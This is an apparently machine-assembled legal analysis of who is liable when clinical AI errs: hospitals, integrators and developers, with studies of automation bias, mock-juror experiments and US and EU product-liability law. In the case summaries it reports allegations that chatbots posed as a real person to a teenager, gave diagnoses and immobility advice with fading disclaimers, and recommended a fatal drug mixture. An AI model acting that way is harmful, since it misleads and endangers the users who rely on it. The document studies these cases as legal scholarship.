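A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, and sometimes for that of independent doctors whom patients reasonably took for its staff. It also has its own duties to take reasonable care over its equipment and to check physicians' competence before admitting them to its staff and again at intervals, typically every two years. A patient could argue that buying an AI system resembles hiring, so the hospital must look into the tool's known errors and certifications, ask how it will fit in with existing staff, and repeat these checks at intervals. Some judges will think this treats software too much like a job applicant. Courts are even less likely to make a hospital supervise each AI recommendation as it appears, since they rarely impose that duty for human doctors.

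*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about artificial jaw joints, is a closer guide to equipment. The state's Court of Appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a badly designed implant that the treating doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital had been negligent in not investigating the implants, and asked whether it should have run a study, read the literature or followed its own patients. The court thought it unwise to impose a costly duty that added little, such as having the hospital repeat the FDA's work with far less data.

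That reasoning supports some duty to test the discharge tool. The FDA has probably never reviewed it, so the hospital's test would not duplicate another. But the objection about data still applies, and a hospital is no better at examining the inside of a language model than the inside of an implant.

### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in 2025, is one of the most direct tests with a language model. The participants were 44 doctors registered in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's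 recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Doctors with unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound advice on the three cases without planted errors, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison, and wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when output is harder to check, and that junior doctors and non-specialists agree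 with wrong answers more often.

Citations should make AI output easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

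In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so doctors already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, a plausible citation seems to have made a wrong answer harder to resist. The omitted warfarin warning is an even harder problem, because a missing sentence has no citation to check.

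Earlier experiments with images had similar results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, whereas the hospital's clinicians had seen good drafts for months. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

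Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This rate understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 include assessments where it was right. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further off.

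All of these experiments used test cases, and the participants knew they were in a study. Most concerned diagnosis, whereas the discharge tool writes documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of clinicians working with language models and found that documentation quality improved while factual error rates stayed at roughly 26 to 36%. Newer models would probably do better than those in the pooled trials. Fewer errors wouldn't necessarily make it easier for clinicians to catch them, though, since people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

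### Does responsibility make doctors check harder?

One reply is that liability will keep clinicians alert. Liu and Wu (2026) tested a similar idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They gave ten written cases to 96 licensed physicians recruited through a Chinese research platform. For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then revise their diagnosis. The researchers varied only what they told each group about how responsibility was divided between physicians and AI developers.

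Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of cases right, against 59.2% in the control group. Those who read that responsibility was shared equally scored 49.6%. That drop could be chance, but their confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility only when their diagnosis conflicted with the AI's scored 71.7%. Greater deference alone does not explain their score, because the equal-responsibility group revised its answers about as often and did worse.

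Each group had only 24 physicians, and a sentence on a screen is a weak substitute for a lawsuit. But the result gives some reason to doubt that placing all the liability on clinicians will, by itself, make them better at checking. It also suggests that having clinicians answer first might help. The reminder depended on a disagreement between physician and AI, which existed because the physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A clinician who opens a finished discharge sheet has no answer of their own to compare it with. The hospital could have the tool ask the clinician for the important drug warnings before it shows its draft. This would take some of the time the tool saves, and someone at the hospital or the integrator would have to decide that it was worth it.

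### When AI help improves results

Doctors also do better with AI in many trials. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a customised GPT-4 system that combined the clinician's analysis with its own. Among 70 clinicians, those using conventional resources reached 75% accuracy, those who saw the AI's opinion at the start reached 85%, and those who consulted it after forming their own reached 82%. A review of related trials in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefits are stronger when clinicians receive AI training or use the tool as part of a collaborative routine.

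Evidence from real clinics is also encouraging. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports a large randomised trial in which a generative AI tool was safe and improved the quality of clinicians' decisions, but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

Clinicians sometimes ignore good advice from AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to Medical Economics, about three quarters of the studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Emanuel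 and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon outperform both physicians and physicians supervising AI at five cognitive tasks. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes in its summary that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human.

If they are right, compulsory sign-off could make average care worse, and the best reason to keep it would be that it gives the patient someone who is responsible. That reason is weaker if that person can't do much about the errors that get through. A tool can raise average accuracy and still leave mistakes that clinicians are bad at noticing, which is roughly what Chanda and colleagues observed. Clinicians may also become less capable than they are now. Medical Economics mentions that endoscopists have already lost some skill after working with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

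### Whom mock jurors blame

Jurors decide most American malpractice cases that go to trial, so researchers have asked ordinary people to judge hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

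When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third if participants were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "nothing there" results that are wrong. This scenario is the closest match to the discharge case, and the result suggests that published error rates could protect the clinician who signed.

The same group later varied the radiologist's routine. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once with the flag already showing, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The hospital usually sets that routine, and a second reading costs it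 money. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality.

Treatment decisions produce a different pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the doctor's decision most reasonable when the AI recommended standard care and the doctor gave it (5.45), and least reasonable when the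 doctor rejected that advice (4.74). When the AI recommended unusual care, accepting it (5.16) and rejecting it (5.03) scored about the same.

Doctors who follow unusual AI advice therefore seem to face less risk before a jury than legal theory suggests. The radiologists may have fared worse because they had no standard treatment to follow, only a scan that the AI had read correctly. All these participants read short descriptions and heard no expert testimony, and most real claims settle before trial. But doctors may well act on what they expect jurors to think. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, argues that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then undergo needless scans and follow-up. Fear of liability could therefore encourage doctors to defer to AI even when its advice is wrong and harmful.

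People blame hospitals as well. Cambridge Judge Business School summarises research by Choi and colleagues (2026) in which people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more inclined to sue, if AI had been involved than if only a doctor had. The effect was weaker when the doctor had worked closely with the AI and formed an independent assessment. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that let respondents name more than one party, 77.4% held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution.

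### How many institutions test what they buy

*Local validation* is an institution's own testing of a system on its data and workflow, before and during use. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) examines how common it is, using the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. According to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, about 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of readmission. Of those, 61% tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

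Hospitals with more money and technical staff tested their predictive AI models more. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models than at those using models from their records vendor. So hospitals tended to test less when they knew less about how a model was made.

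Testing had improved by the 2024 survey. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those that did, 71% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. Among hospitals in a larger system, 76% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Independent hospitals were also less likely to monitor models after adoption (38% against 62%).

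These figures probably overstate hospitals' ability to test a discharge tool. About half of the hospitals answered, and the survey did not ask how thorough the tests were. A predictive model is also much easier to check than generated text. A computer can compare the readmission forecast with what happened after thirty days, but a person has to check a discharge sheet against the chart to find what it omits. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* adds that hospitals with the most robust evaluation practices tended to adopt generative AI more cautiously, which may mean some quicker adopters were less ready to test it.

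Banks have a more settled routine for checking models. Recommended practice in finance is that front-line staff, a separate risk team and internal auditors each review them. The Dutch tax authority either had no such review of its fraud scores or had one that failed. A school district that buys a grading tool is unlikely to have a risk team, and is probably more like a small rural hospital than a bank.

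### Checks that only one party can run

The discharge example shows that a modest hospital could do a lot if it chose its tests well. Reading random sheets is a weak test for rare errors. If a hospital reads *n* random sheets and finds no error, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*, so ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean sheets. Suppose the hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, audits every hundredth sheet, and gives one patient in 200 a risky combination of warfarin and an antibiotic. Its auditors would read such a patient's sheet about once every two years.

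A better test uses a fixed set of invented patients. A pharmacist could write fifty, each taking two drugs that interact dangerously, and the hospital could run them through the tool every week. If the update made the tool omit the warning one time in twenty, the first run afterward would have about a 92% chance of revealing at least one omission. The hospital would not need to know that the model had changed. It could also measure how many errors its clinicians catch, which no outside company can do for a particular ward. To do this, it would plant errors in a few drafts, as the Pakistani trial did, and remove them before any sheet reached a patient.

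| Check | Who can run it | What that party needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Whether drafts match this hospital's charts | Hospital | Access to the tool's output and records |
| How often its own clinicians catch errors | Hospital | A way to insert test errors, from the integrator |
| Whether the tool still passes a fixed set of cases | Hospital or integrator | Notice of updates, so that it can test before patients are affected |
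| Whether the instruction to be concise interacts badly with a new model | Integrator | Early access to the new version |
| What changed between versions, and when | Developer | Nothing |
| Whether the same failure is appearing in many customers' products | Developer | Reports from integrators and hospitals |

Even the weekly test would leave up to a week's worth of patients exposed. Only the developer can give notice before a change, or keep the old version running while its customers test the new one. A hospital also cannot learn from errors at other hospitals unless somebody collects reports of them.

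Independent hospitals test least, so they may need the integrator to run the fixed cases for them. One set of cases could serve hundreds of hospitals, but it would miss any problem specific to one hospital, such as a local abbreviation for warfarin that the tool misreads.

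## When is an AI developer liable as the maker of a defective product?

Only the developer knows what changed when it updated the model behind the discharge tool, yet it has no contract with the hospital or the patient. Product liability is the part of private law most likely to apply to such a company. Since the 1960s, American courts have let injured people sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it or, in principle, proving it was careless. To use this law against the developer, the patient would have to persuade a court that a model is a product and that this one was defective, then overcome a rule that protects companies that only supply a part.

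### Three kinds of defect

The *Restatement (Third)* recognises three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful it was. A *design defect* affects every unit. It exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. A *warning defect* exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting them made the product unreasonably dangerous.

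Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. A jury deciding whether an alternative design was reasonable makes much the same judgment as a jury in a negligence case, except that it judges the product rather than its maker. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. A design is also defective there if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

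Ordinary software has almost no manufacturing defects, because every copy is identical. A language model can write two different sheets for two patients with the same chart, so a lawyer could argue that the bad sheet has a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle. The maker would answer that this variation is part of the design, and a court would probably agree. The patient has a good argument that the integrator's design was defective. Hospitals have long used conventional programs that look up drug pairs in a database, and the integrator could have had one add the warfarin warning whatever the model wrote. It is much harder to name a better design for the model itself.

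### Is software a product?

The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and lets courts include other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, in a case brought against a publisher by two people who had relied on its encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten the wrong ones and needed liver transplants. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and remarked that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be treated differently from a book.

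*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is closer to the institutional cases. New Jersey judges used a scoring system to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A woman whose son was killed, allegedly by a man released under that system, sued the foundation that developed it. The Third Circuit held that the system was not a product, partly because nobody had distributed it commercially and partly because it consisted of information and recommendations. A draft discharge sheet is also a recommendation to a professional, but the integrator sells its tool.

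Social media companies have argued for years that they provide services, not products, and judges have disagreed with each other about whether that is right. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms. Whether a platform counts as a product may therefore matter less than either side's lawyers suggest, at least when there is good evidence of what the company knew.

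### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. She alleged that the app's design passed software off to a child as a real person, and even as a lover. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that Character Technologies replied that strict product liability could not apply because software is not a tangible good.

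In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product for claims about flaws in its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" that users encountered in it. Under that ruling, product liability would cover a claim about a missing age check but not one about a cruel sentence in a chat.

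A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The defendants did not get permission to appeal (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026 (ArentFox Schiff, *AI in Health Care*, 2026), so no jury considered whether the design was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question in *Garcia* as open when the case settled. Conway had answered it only to decide whether the case could continue.

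In the case of the missing warning, the parties would dispute which side of Conway's line the omission falls on. The defence would argue that the patient is complaining about the content of a document. The patient would argue that the tool failed at the one job the integrator sold it to do, and that the causes, an instruction to be concise and a change of model, were design choices. The patient has the stronger argument, because the Ninth Circuit's remark about software that fails to do its job describes the case almost exactly.

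### Winters and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Most of the pending American cases against chatbot makers concern ChatGPT. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy consolidated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs' request for consolidation covered eight cases, five of them over deaths, including those of two boys aged 16 and 17, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs criticise ChatGPT's individual sentences less than its features, which include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with the user.

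OpenAI denies that its product caused the harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its answer in the case of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which was that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Murphy's order put challenges to the complaints on hold until a trial judge was assigned, and no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product appears to have followed. A federal judge has refused to pause a similar case to wait for the state proceedings, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, so the two courts may give different answers.

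*Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026 and since joined to the coordinated cases, is the closest of them to medicine. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had spent years looking for an explanation of his symptoms. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began by asking ChatGPT-4o general questions, then uploaded his X-rays and laboratory results. In October 2024 the chatbot still advised him to consult a health care provider. He alleges that it later diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a nervous system disorder, drew up a recovery plan and told him to stay in his recliner, and that it gave fewer disclaimers as the conversations grew longer. In July 2025 he nearly died when blood clots reached both lungs. His doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

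Winters brings eight claims, including defective design and failure to warn, each in strict liability and in negligence, and a claim that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. He wants damages and an order requiring ChatGPT to refuse to diagnose or treat and to end conversations in a medical emergency. No court has ruled on any of this.

His difficulty is that bad advice looks like the "ideas or expressions" that Conway left outside product law. In the complaint, he therefore blames the features around the advice, such as the memory and the fading disclaimers. The fading is the most promising of these, since a safeguard that weakens with use is a fault in how the product works, whatever the topic.

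Another of his claims relies partly on a California statute that prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice, but that statute took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after he was injured. The claim also relies on the state's much older ban on unlicensed medical practice, which was already in force.

Classifying an AI system as a product would also affect what evidence the jury hears. California generally keeps evidence of a company's later safety improvements out of negligence trials, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this protection does not extend to strict liability. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a model that it said had 71% fewer factual problems in health answers, after more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 responses. Winters would like a jury to hear this as proof that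 a safer design was possible, but the jury probably would not hear it in a case based only on negligence.

Other suits concern medicines, as the discharge example does. In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a student, alleged that ChatGPT had recommended the mixture of Xanax and kratom on which he overdosed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents blame their daughter's death on a schedule the chatbot designed for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. In all these cases OpenAI built the model and the product and supplied it to the person who was hurt. Even if every plaintiff won, the cases would not settle how liability works when a hospital and an integrator stand between the developer and the patient.

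### When the developer supplies only a part

A *component supplier* makes a part that another company builds into a finished product. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes the supplier liable in two situations. Either the part was defective and the defect caused the harm, or the supplier substantially took part in integrating the part into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A supplier of a sound part that somebody else used badly is not liable, because otherwise a valve supplier, for example, would need engineers who understood every machine containing its valves and could question its customers' design decisions.

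The best-known example involves implants like those in the New Mexico hospital case. Vitek made jaw implants partly from Teflon that it bought from DuPont, and the implants broke up in patients' jaws. DuPont had told Vitek that it made Teflon for industrial purposes and that Vitek must judge for itself whether the material was suitable for use in the body. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont and hospitals. Federal appeals courts sided with DuPont because the Teflon itself was not defective. In 1998 Congress went further and passed a law shielding suppliers of implant materials and parts from liability, because suppliers had begun refusing to sell to implant makers.

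A developer would argue that its model is like the Teflon, because it can write poetry or computer code, it was not built for discharge sheets, and the integrator decided to use it for them. Much of this argument is fair. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats things that work on their own, such as a truck chassis, as components when others build on them, so a model's ability to work alone does not exclude it from the rule.

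But DuPont could not alter the Teflon already in a patient's jaw. When an integrator reaches the model over the internet, the developer performs the computation behind every sheet and can replace the model overnight. I expect this difference to matter a good deal, although the *Restatement* does not address it and no appeals court seems to have done so for a language model. The difference largely disappears if the integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, because then nobody else can update it.

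Under the first part of the rule, a model that invented drug doses in every product built on it would plausibly be defective in itself, but one that became somewhat terser would not be. The omission in the discharge case came from combining that terseness with the integrator's instruction. To hold the developer liable for the combination, the patient would have to use the second part of the rule and show substantial participation. Publishing a guide for customers or answering technical questions is unlikely to be enough, but sending engineers to help design the discharge tool, or tuning a version of the model for it, might well be.

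In *Garcia*, an early ruling, Judge Conway let the claims against Google go ahead because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google supplied a component and took a substantial part in building it into the app. Mealey's *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025) described the ruling more loosely, reporting that Google's involvement in the technology made it answerable. Google's ties to Character Technologies were unusually close. The company's founders had worked at Google, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes allegations that Google decided in 2021 not to launch their model after employees raised concerns about it. It would be much harder to make the same case against a developer that sells access to thousands of integrators on standard terms.

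### Negligence with a malfunction doctrine

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts should rely mainly on negligence. A general-purpose model can be a speaker, a tool or an agent in almost any field, and he thinks negligence is flexible enough to cover all these roles. Product liability fits poorly when a company gives a model away, grants private access to it or uses it only internally.

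He objects to strict liability mainly because developers cannot charge for all the benefits their models bring to others. A developer that had to pay for every harm its model caused would therefore have reason to hold back models that were useful on balance. Under negligence, a court can count the benefits the developer cannot charge for when it decides what care was reasonable.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Courts would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a model acts much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also adopt a *malfunction doctrine*. In product cases, a jury may infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home, for example, the owner need not show which part broke. Ramakrishnan would likewise let a negligence case reach the jury without further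 proof of what the developer did wrong if the model behaved much like someone committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance.

Other scholars want stricter rules. Renee Henson defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, and Gabriel Weil would add punitive damages. Weil objects that negligence requires a plaintiff to point to a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped, so a developer could take every known precaution, release a model that nobody knows how to make reliably safe, and owe nothing. Catherine Sharkey, who has written mainly about AI in medical devices, prefers a product liability framework.

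The argument from uncollected benefits seems weaker than Ramakrishnan makes it for tools sold to institutions, because a hospital pays the integrator, the integrator pays the developer, and each price can include something for accidents. The argument is stronger for free models and open research. Weil's objection is also somewhat weaker once a malfunction doctrine exists, because the plaintiff can get a trial without identifying the missing precaution. With that doctrine, negligence is close to the law of defective design, and the remaining disagreement is mostly over who bears the loss when a developer can show that it was careful.

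In the discharge case, the malfunction doctrine would help the patient more against the integrator than against the developer. The integrator sold a tool for writing discharge instructions, and the tool left out a vital one. The developer's documentation warned that answers could be incomplete, and one omitted sentence does not clearly violate what anyone may expect from a general-purpose model.

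Ramakrishnan acknowledges that any kind of liability gives developers who expect lawsuits a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks. A hospital has the same disincentive to audit its own discharge sheets. He concludes that liability cannot replace regulation in advance, in which government or neutral experts check how developers investigate their models.

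### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would settle the American dispute by statute. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would class AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. At least two other senators support it, Peter Welch and Angus King, who joined in March 2026. The bill has not become law, and like the RISE Act it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

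Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and products that were unreasonably dangerous when sold. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, a breach of a safety law would count as a defect, and a jury could infer a defect from some kinds of incident, which resembles the malfunction doctrine. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. A major unauthorised change by a deployer would also limit the developer's strict liability.

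The hospital in the discharge example did neither of those things, so the bill would leave it to ordinary malpractice law. The integrator's liability would depend largely on whether writing instructions for a model counts as substantially modifying it. Calling the system a product settles the easiest issue for the patient, but it does not by itself show that a general-purpose model was defective because it grew terser.

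Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. The RISE Act would instead give developers who publish their documentation an immunity that overrides state claims. Congress has had these two nearly opposite proposals before it since 2025 and has adopted neither.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

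European Union Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved this date from the 9 December given in the published text. Products sold earlier generally remain under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies one can bring it under the new rules, because the recitals treat the modified product as newly supplied on the day of the update.

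The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects the software causes. Information is still not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad health advice did not make the newspaper defective. A developer may try to extend that ruling to a chatbot's answers, but this should be less likely to succeed because the new Directive expressly covers software and a program that generates advice does more than convey it.

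**Defects and updates.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the effect of other products likely to be used with it, and whether it can keep learning. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the product. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An update that another company makes with the manufacturer's consent counts as within the manufacturer's control.

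More than one company can be liable for a defective product. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that made it defective, if the component was added under the finished product maker's control. A component maker is not liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is also treated as its manufacturer, but is not liable for defects unrelated to the change. Companies liable for the same damage are *jointly and severally* liable, so the injured person can collect the whole loss from any of them.

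**Evidence.** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. Disclosure may be the largest change in countries where parties have had little access to each other's files. The law firm Reed Smith warns companies that in many member states their in-house lawyers' messages are not privileged.

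These rules work less well against a company that never tested its product. A court can presume a defect when an integrator hides its test results, but an integrator that ran no tests has no results to hide. The claimant must then rely on the presumption for complex products or on whatever records the hospital kept.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The Directive excludes financial loss without any such damage, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own. A person wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI therefore cannot claim, and neither can a student marked down by a school's AI. Nor can a hospital recover the cost of paying staff to phone every patient discharged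 since an update.

#### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to prepare by 9 December 2026. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven more had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

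Some of those states will have caught up during the autumn. In any that miss the deadline, a patient generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but this helps the patient only where that law can be read that way.

National laws implementing the Directive will also differ. Manufacturers normally have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and a developer would want to use it for strange behaviour in a new model. Finland has long refused to allow this defence and will continue to do so. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold for the presumption that helps claimants in cases about complex products, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

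In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People harmed by discrimination or a wrong credit decision, and patients suing a hospital for careless use of AI, therefore depend on national fault rules and on privacy and equality law.

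### Who pays for the missing warfarin warning?

Suppose the same omission injures one patient in California and another in Lithuania, in 2027.

| Party | The Californian patient's claim | The Lithuanian patient's claim | Where that party can look for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Negligence in choosing, testing or checking the tool | National medical liability law, outside the Directive | Integrator, and perhaps developer, under national or state law or a contract |
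| Integrator | Defective design, inadequate warning or negligence | Liability as manufacturer, without proof of fault | Developer, if it shares liability or the contract allows |
| Developer | Negligence, or product liability if the model was defective in itself or the developer helped design the tool | Liability as maker of a defective component | Integrator, on the same conditions |

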